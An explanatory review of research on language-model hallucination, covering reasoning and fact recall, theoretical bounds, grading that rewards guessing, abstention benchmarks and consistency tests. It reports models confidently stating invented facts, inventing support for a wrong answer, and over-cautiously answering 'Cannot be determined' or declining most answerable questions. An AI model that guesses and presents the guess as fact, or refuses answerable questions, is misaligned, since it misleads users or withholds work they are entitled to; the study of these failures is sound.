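The argument is sound, but it applies only to facts that are missing from the model's weights. A model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it when asked directly, and then reasoning could help. A model can also produce statements that weren't in its training data, for example by calculating a product that appears in no document. The argument shows that the information available to the model is limited, but it doesn't show how often the model will make false claims, because a model that lacks a fact can decline to answer.

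### Reasoning can bring out facts that a direct answer misses

In tests of 13 models, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separated facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but couldn't recall. The leading models had stored nearly all the facts, yet failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering directly. With reasoning, that fell to 11 to 12%.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models answer factual questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered, without web search, 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which makes questions by inserting names into fixed templates. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least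 one of k answers is right.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Breaking questions into parts doesn't explain the gain, since about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the more complex ones did not clearly benefit more. Nor does a high pass@k make a model reliable. A model that spreads its guesses more widely is more likely to hit the right answer by luck, and a user with 100 different answers still has to choose one. But reasoning also raised the accuracy of single answers, as these results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show:

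| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler text in place of reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only chains that recalled facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only chains whose recalled facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The filler was the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. This text has no useful content, so the gain must come from the extra computation the model does while processing it. A single copy helped less, but on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no such benefit from a row of dots, but their model had no training in long reasoning.

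Filler never fully matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered too. The researchers extracted the facts the model recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k. In one case, the model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but named the right one when given its own list of the earlier kings. The list came from the model's own weights, so the result is compatible with the premise that a controller adds no information, but it shows that thinking longer can help with a simple factual question.

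The recalled facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each fact separately, and discarded chains that contained no facts or any fact it couldn't confirm or refute. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains with only true facts ended in a correct answer, versus 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

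The gap could arise because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with a false fact against that of chains without one. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where equal success rates would give a slope of 1. Some of these rates came from as few as ten chains, and random noise flattens such a line, so the true effect may be smaller. The researchers didn't insert the false facts, so the comparison can't prove that they caused the wrong answers.

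The last two rows of the table show results from simulating a choice among finished chains. The gain in the final row depends on a checker with web search, so it doesn't come from the model's memory alone.

Simply telling a reasoning model to think step by step helps much less. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the instruction raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1% and 1.3%.

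### Facts that appear only once in training

A gap in memory doesn't by itself explain why a model invents an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical explanation that covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule can predict.

Suppose a model trains on a million reports of people's lunches, and 200,000 of them contain a fact that appears in no other report. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of future reports will contain facts that were not in the training data. A model that predicts text well should give about 20% of its probability to lunches that aren't in its training data. Nearly all of these possible lunches never happened, and the training data doesn't show which ones did. So about 20% of the lunch reports the model generates will be false.

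Their simplest theorem makes this precise. It assumes that:

- the training documents come independently from one unchanging source, with at most one arbitrary fact each and no errors;
- there are at least eˢ false claims for every true one;
- given the training data, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future text;
- the model writes without a prompt.

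Then for any training algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

Here g(H) is the rate at which the model generates false claims, n is the number of training documents, and MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Mis is the model's miscalibration, calculated by grouping claims by the probability the model gives them and comparing those probabilities with how often the claims occur in real text. In the lunch example, with a perfectly calibrated model, δ = 0.01 and a million false claims for every true one, the bound is just over 19%.

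Kalai and Vempala warn that their bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Training after pretraining can reduce hallucination but make the model less calibrated, and the bound is meaningless when miscalibration (Mis) is large. They also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, or to get arithmetic wrong.

### Why generating is at least as hard as judging

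In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They compared generating a response with the simpler task of deciding whether a given response is valid. Half the test cases are valid responses from the training distribution and half are random errors. A response is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold.

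Their first theorem covers any base model, meaning one that has had only its initial training on text, and any training distribution without errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

Here, err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its error rate when judging whether a response is valid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). V_c and E_c are the sets of valid and wrong responses to a prompt c, and the theorem uses the largest V_c and the smallest E_c over all prompts. The threshold for judging is 1/min|E_c|. Miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

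A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test cases, it must give wrong answers at least 20 − 0.5 = 19.5% of the time.

A second theorem returns to facts that appear once. It assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others, and that the training data contain either that answer or "I don't know". For any training algorithm and N training examples, with probability at least 99%,

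err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where sr is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. If sr is 20% and the model is calibrated, a billion birthday examples give a bound of about 18.9%. With a million examples it is only about 7.7%, because the third term is then almost 12 points.

Both theorems become weak when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could use a database of answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, but calibration in this sense isn't what most users want.

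Two of their examples show where reasoning can help and where it can't. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted one. The letters are in the prompt, so the model only has to count them. But when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. More reasoning steps can't supply the date if it isn't in the model's weights.

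### Grading that rewards a guess

Further training could teach a base model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. If a right answer gets one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. They prove that under any such grading, declining never has the highest expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of grading.

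They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so an answer that is right with probability p is worth

p − 9(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.9, and a model that is less sure does better to decline.

The incentive to guess also applies to reasoning models. In R1-Zero's training, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned no reward for correctness. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because when it finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know". A version of this argument appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

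### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues go further and claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a program that always returns an answer, and the truth as a function f that gives one correct output for every input. Their main theorem is that for every computable model there is a computable f on which the model, at every stage of its training, gives wrong outputs for infinitely many inputs.

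The proof constructs f from the models' own answers:

1. List the models, including every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to sᵢ as any text that differs from the answers of h₀ to hᵢ.

h₀ is wrong on every question by construction, h₁ is wrong on every question from s₁ onwards, and each later hᵢ is wrong on every question from sᵢ onwards. Reasoning steps don't help, because a model with its chain of thought is still a program and the same proof applies to it.

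One objection is that f is artificial. Its "correct" answers are defined as whatever the models did not say, so the proof gives no evidence that the same result holds for real facts such as birthdays or chemical symbols. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof and acknowledges that it assumes a truth function defined outside the set of models.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many kinds of error, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

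They prove that some training procedure can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, with probability as close to 1 as desired. This holds for any truth function if every question has an acceptable answer, the training answers are all acceptable, and the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions. The procedure in the proof memorises answers, and the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. The proof therefore counters the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but it doesn't offer a practical way to build a model.

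The other objection is that a model can decline to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that, for a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, a program that always finishes and never gives a wrong yes or no must decline to answer for some statements that the theory proves or refutes. This limits how much a truthful system can answer, but it does not force the system to state anything false.

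*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related proof by Bastounis and colleagues that a system must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem if it reasons consistently and always answers. Their solution is again a system that can say "I don't know".

### How errors build up over a chain

A more practical argument concerns length. If every step has to be right and each has a 98% chance, independently of the others, then ten steps are all right with probability

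0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The assumptions behind this estimate are often wrong, so long chains of recalled facts may be more reliable than it suggests.

Errors tend to fall on the same questions, so steps are not independent. As an extreme case, suppose a model gets every step right on 90% of questions and every step wrong on the rest. Then 90% of its steps are right, and 90% of its ten-step chains are flawless, compared with 35% if steps were independent.

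A model can also revise its steps. If it fixed four of every five errors and never spoiled a correct step, steps that start out right 90% of the time would end up right 98% of the time, and all ten steps in a ten-step chain would be right 82% of the time. A chain with a false step can also still reach the correct answer. In the audit by Gekhman and colleagues, 26.4% of chains containing a false fact did so on SimpleQA-Verified and 32.2% on EntityQuestions.

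A model may justify an error instead of correcting it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new conversation, without the earlier answer in the context, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

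GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, far below chance. This was partly because all the questions in a set had the same right answer, so a bias towards the other answer greatly lowered its score. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", it made no errors on the senator questions, and its error rate fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

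Zhang and colleagues suggested training models to backtrack, which later reasoning models do. A controller can also have a claim checked in a fresh context that leaves out the answer it supports. This works better for a calculation such as 13 × 745, which the model can redo, than for a fact the model misremembers.

### Prone to invent facts, but not bound to

A model that reasons only from memory is prone to invent facts, but the evidence doesn't show that it always must. Invention is nearly unavoidable only when the answer doesn't follow from anything in the weights or the prompt and the model has to give one anyway, because it can then be right only by luck. A model that can decline to answer doesn't have to say anything false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also points out.

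The claim that models are prone to inventing facts has better support, because initial training gives probability to plausible claims the model has never encountered, and most grading then rewards guessing. More reasoning can help the model recall a stored fact, but it can also introduce a false one. If the fact isn't in the model's memory, a chain, tree or graph can reduce false answers only by getting the model to decline to answer more often.

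## Measuring whether more reasoning lowers hallucination

A hallucination rate means little unless we also know how many questions the model answered. For questions with short factual answers, a grader can sort the replies into c right, i wrong and n declined. Three measures follow:

false claims per question = i / (c + i + n)

false claims per attempted answer = i / (c + i)

abstention rate = n / (c + i + n)

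The hallucination rate per question equals the rate per attempt times the share of questions attempted. A method can therefore lower the rate per question by improving the answers or by getting the model to answer less often.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses another measure to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right. If no answers are partly right, this is i / (i + n), where i is the number of wrong answers and n is the number of questions the model didn't answer.

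These measures can disagree. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions twice, first with short reasoning and then with long reasoning:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | False per question | False per attempt | Wrong as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| Long reasoning | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |

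With long reasoning, the model gives more correct answers and more false ones. Researchers could report from the same replies that hallucination rose by half, fell slightly or doubled, depending on how they calculate the rate. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the rate per attempt, which is the share of the model's answers that are false. Someone loading the answers into a database needs the rate per question, which also counts the questions the model didn't answer, to estimate how many entries will be false.

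Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, which rises from 10 to 20 in this example. Because a wrong answer cancels a right one, guessing improves the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is too low for uses such as medical advice.

### HalluWorld's three worlds

HalluWorld, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, consists of three artificial worlds. The gridworld has 33 levels and 839 questions. The model reads descriptions of rooms with balls, keys, doors, fire and rising water, and the simulator supplies the correct answers. For most chess questions, software plays 14 random legal moves from a real puzzle position, and a chess engine works out the answers. The terminal world has 529 questions about recordings of GPT-4o-mini working through 110 software tasks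 at the command line.

There are five kinds of question:

| Kind | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read off something in view | What colour is the ball one square right and two ahead? |
| Memory | Keep track over many observations | How many black pieces did White capture in this list of moves? |
| Cause | Work out what an action would lead to | If White makes this move, will the side to move be in check? |
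| Uncertainty | Recognise that the evidence can't settle the question | What is in a sealed room the model has never seen? |
| Compound | Combine several of these skills | Give a legal move after 50 moves, with no board shown |

Chess has no uncertainty questions because the answer can always be determined from the board. The labels are least reliable in the terminal world, where GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers from the recordings and also judged which questions were answerable.

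Liu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two models in the gridworld, with these percentages of false answers:

| Model and questions | None | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5, cause | 24.5 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 24.7 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, cause | 19.7 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 25.9 | 27.1 |

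GPT-5.5's overall rate changes by 0.2 points, which is too small to be meaningful. Sonnet does slightly worse with reasoning than without it at every level of effort, mainly because of the questions about cause. Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern, and its rate on those questions rises from 20.1% to 25.2% with medium effort.

Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model has to simulate what happens next, a longer chain gives it more chances to invent an intermediate state. Some levels have notice boards that give false rules, and the models tended to trust written notices over what they could observe. Even an accurate notice could raise the error rate. On one level, Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning was wrong 42.0% of the time with a correct notice board and 28.4% of the time with no board.

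Reasoning helped much more in the other two worlds. These are the percentages of false answers with reasoning off and at medium effort:

| World | Model | Off | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.9 | 22.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7 | 19.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 24.7 |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8 | 17.8 |

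Many of the chess questions have yes-or-no answers, so an error rate near 50% on those is no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 made almost no errors when it had room to work through the moves. Its error rate on questions about cause fell from 43% to 1%, so longer reasoning doesn't make such questions harder in general. Some of the difference between the chess and gridworld results may be because the rules of chess are familiar from training, while the gridworld's rules are partly invented.

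The terminal results are less encouraging about whether reasoning helps a model abstain. When the evidence couldn't settle the question and GPT-5.5 should have said so, it gave a wrong answer 19.2% of the time without reasoning, 23.1% at medium effort and 15.7% at high effort. At high effort it made almost no other errors, so these wrong answers made up most of its remaining false claims.

### Why reasoning models look better as a group

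In the terminal world, the reasoning models gave false answers to between 5.9% and 21.0% of questions, and the other models to between 26.3% and 56.5%. This is weak evidence that reasoning caused the difference. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256, which leaves little room for even an ordinary chain of thought. The models in the two groups also differ in size and training. Liu and colleagues say the gap should count as an upper limit on the real difference in ability.

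The grouping also does not hold in the gridworld, where Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning had a rate of 5.9% and only GPT-5.5 did better. Comparing one model at different settings avoids differences in training. In those comparisons, models did better with reasoning in chess and the terminal but not in the gridworld.

### Recalling facts with more reasoning

HalluWorld puts the evidence in the prompt, so it doesn't test what a model remembers. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported early evidence that newer reasoning models can hallucinate more when they answer from memory. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 47% and 16% for the earlier o1 and 36% and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rates for o3 and o1 were closer, at 51% and 44%.

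OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims, so it makes more true ones and more false ones. If PersonQA's accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 declined about 37% of them and o3 about 8%. Of the questions they attempted, o1 got about 25% wrong and o3 about 36%, perhaps because the extra questions o3 answered were harder. Both are reasoning models, so this comparison can't show whether reasoning itself raises hallucination.

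*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports a better test, which varied how long each of 14 models reasoned without access to outside sources. The test used 800 SimpleQA questions, 600 questions resembling ordinary web searches, and the 824 questions in FRAMES, which require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Most of the models were instructed to answer only if they were sure.

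They also compared six models with reasoning off, or nearly off, and on. Some of the results, with the last column calculated from the others, were:

| Model and test | Right, off → on | False per question, off → on | False per attempt, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% | 42% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
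| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |

False claims per question fell in 8 of the 12 comparisons on SimpleQA and FRAMES. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gave both more correct answers and more false ones when it could reason. It declined 75% of the questions with reasoning almost off but answered most of them once it could reason, and the answers it gave were much more likely to be correct. Qwen3-8B's false claims per question fell by 47 points on SimpleQA because it declined far more often, although its knowledge did not improve.

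### When the reasoning gets longer still

Once reasoning was on, adding more seldom helped. On all three tests, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised false claims per question by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Two models improved, Grok-3 mini by 4.4 points and a distilled version of R1 by more than 12.

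Most of these changes came from how often the models declined to answer. If accuracy doesn't rise, each extra question a model attempts adds a false answer. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it declined in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in the rest.

Zhao and colleagues also turn the argument that a controller adds no information into a numerical limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds an amount of information I about the right one, then

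chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday the model has no information about, this bound on the miss rate is only about 88%, although a blind guess would miss 364 times in 365. The bound counts declining to answer as a miss, so it doesn't show how many of the misses will be false claims.

Zhao and colleagues also report signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b. In one example, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented support until it was "fairly sure", and answered with that wrong year. On SimpleQA, false final answers first appeared on average 17.2% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 45.7% at low effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the false answers probably appeared after more tokens. The finding is consistent with the model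 returning to an answer long after first writing it, but not with it settling on the answer sooner.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the amount of reasoning. When not told to answer only if sure, Qwen3-8B gave false answers to over 90% of SimpleQA questions, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on over 70%. Adding that instruction made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline more than 80% of questions, so Zhao and colleagues left it out for those two models. The differences between models in their study therefore partly reflect different prompts.

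Voting lowered hallucination more consistently than longer reasoning did. Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 15 samples from each of five models. False claims per question fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and about 5 for o3-mini, while accuracy hardly changed for most of them. False claims fell mainly because the vote more often ended in "I don't know". For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, 73.9% of the false answers that disappeared became "I don't know", and the other 26.1% became right answers.

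### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no answer, which is a different ability from declining questions whose answers they have forgotten. It uses more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about something that nobody knows. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model withholds a definite answer.

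One comparison isolated the effect of reasoning training by testing two reasoning models against the models they were built from: a distilled R1 against Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 against Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer, was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. It also dropped on maths and science questions with key information removed, where the reasoning models often invented the missing details. With s1.1, raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention stayed the same or got worse.

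The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* describes a similar failure, in which reasoning models' internal states indicate that a problem has no solution, but the models still don't decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them decline many more answerable questions.

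The 24% figure comes from two pairs of older open models, and results were mixed when OpenAI's o1 was run at different levels of reasoning effort. The small model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. AbstentionBench is good evidence that rewarding right answers can weaken abstention, but not that reasoning training necessarily weakens it.

### How often recent models guess

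When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on that version, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54.

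Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68%, but its net score is only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. Combined with its net score, that means it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can check the answers, and Carbon is better for someone who can't.

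Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, had the lowest rate, 1%, which shows how well a model can do on this measure by declining to answer.

A new release can also be more accurate but less cautious. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% with Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and the net score didn't change. These results compare different models, so they can't show how much of any difference comes from reasoning.

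### Testing trees and graphs directly

Nearly all of this evidence is about chain length, with a little about voting. HalluWorld, AbstentionBench and the tests by Zhao and colleagues don't include a tree or graph run by a controller. Their results may carry over when the same model writes and scores every branch, but that is an inference. Abstention could also work differently in a tree or graph, because a controller could be set to reply "I don't know" when no candidate scores well enough. Yao's tree and Besta's graph don't do this and return their best-scoring candidate however low its score.

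One direct comparison comes from Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*. They ran several prompting methods on 1,500 pairs of examples from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs factual texts with hallucinated ones in dialogue, question answering and summarisation. They also trained each model to reason with causal graphs. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and higher accuracy is better:

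| Model | Chain | Vote over chains | Tree | Graph | Causal-graph training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 43.4% | 50.9% | 47.9% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.6% | 35.7% | 41.1% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 46.2% | 42.1% | 50.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.9% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 46.9% | 51.7% |

The tree beat the chain on three of the four models, by at most 2.3 points. The graph beat the chain on two, by 4.7 and 3.0 points, and lost on the other two. With 1,500 independent answers per method, the margin of error on a difference would be about 3.6 points, so only the graph's lead on the DeepSeek model is clearly larger than chance could explain. The comparison also didn't hold randomness settings or the token budget fixed across methods.

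HaluEval's usual task is to judge whether a given text contains a hallucination. If Li and colleagues used it that way, the scores measure how well each method detects false claims in the text it is given, not how often it makes its own. Guessing would then score about 50%, and only one of the 16 prompting results in the table is above that. The vote's score of 35.7% is far enough below 50% to suggest a systematic problem, such as replies the grader couldn't read. These results give little reason to prefer any of the prompting methods for reducing hallucination.

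### What causal-graph training adds

In the trained method, each node of the graph is a variable in the question, rather than a thought as in graph of thoughts, and each arrow means that one variable affects another. In one training problem, a husband affects both his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the alarm. Given some probabilities, the model must work out whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, apart from his effect through his wife. The model learns to write out this causal graph, reason through it in steps, and then answer.

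Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write the training examples from an existing set of causal puzzles and checked its answers against the known ones, which left 6,357 examples. They expanded these to 25,368 by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows. Llama's accuracy on held-out puzzles from the same set rose to 95.3%, compared with 72.9% for the best prompting method.

The gains on HaluEval were smaller than the paper's headline figure of about 10% suggests. For Llama, the trained model beat a vote over chains by 11.5 points but beat the best prompting method, a chain with instructions for causal reasoning, by only 3.2 points. For the DeepSeek model, it beat graph prompting by 0.2 points.

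Li and colleagues tested whether the causal graphs mattered by also training each model on the same questions and answers without the graphs or the reasoning steps. Those versions scored 2.6 to 10.0 points lower on HaluEval than the fully trained ones. Because they removed both the graphs and the written reasoning, the difference could come from training on R1's reasoning in any form. Training a model on ordinary chains of thought for the same questions would show whether the causal graphs help.

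## Checking that steps and answers agree with one another

Unlike a hallucination test, a test for contradictions doesn't need an answer key, because when two claims can't both be true, at least one must be false, even if nobody knows which. Anyone can therefore run such a test on their own questions to a model. A model that passes may still be wrong, like the one that always answers "Murakami".

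### Negated and reworded questions

The simplest test is to ask the model about a statement and its negation in separate conversations. Exactly one of them is true, so the model should accept one and reject the other. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* includes a similar rule that a model that accepts both p and "p implies q" should also accept q.

A good consistency test also needs some rewordings that reverse the right answer. Otherwise, a model that replies "yes" to everything would get a perfect score, because it would never contradict itself across versions that mean the same thing.

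Gu and Chen included both kinds of rewording, and their results by question type explain why extra reasoning left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. On stacked negations, such as whether it is not the case that cats are not mammals, reasoning raised the share of fully correct sets from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", it lowered the share from 92% to 20%. Most of the new failures came from too much caution rather than reversed logic. The model replied "Cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions and was wrong every time.

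Accuracy also depended on the type of rewording. GPT-5.4-mini without extra reasoning got both versions right 98.7% of the time when the new version only changed the sentence to the passive voice, but 72.4% of the time when it turned "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

A model that gives probabilities needs a similar check, since the chance that a claim is true and the chance that it is false must add up to one. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), a Qwen model given the relevant evidence met this condition exactly in 215 of 288 pairs, and a Llama model did so in 210. The evidence reduced the average discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but increased it for a Gemma model, so providing evidence doesn't reliably make a model consistent.

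Training can reduce these failures. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B changed its prediction between logically equivalent versions of a question. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it did so for 30 to 38% of questions, depending on the training method and the type of rewording. A version of reinforcement learning aimed at logical structure reduced this to 14 to 22%.

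Instability is also a sign that an answer may be wrong. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release one in any year. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how far the answers shifted. Averaged over 16 models on a set of hard factual questions, this measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 79% for agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question. On high-school statistics, the new measure's figure was only 60%, where chance would give 50%.

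### Chains of comparisons

If a model answers that A came before B and B came before C, it shouldn't also answer that C came before A. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested 12 models on sets of 20 dated items. They asked about every pair in both orders and drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are compatible, a program can put the items in an order that makes every arrow point forwards. If they aren't, some arrows form a loop. For N items, the score is

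inconsistency = arrows pointing backwards / (N(N − 1) / 2).

Finding the order with the fewest backward arrows is computationally hard, so the researchers approximated it. The true inconsistency may therefore be lower than the score. Across three sets, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.1% and 9.5%, GPT-4o between 1.1% and 13.7%, the reasoning model o4-mini between 3.7% and 14.7%, and Llama-3-8B between 24% and 27%.

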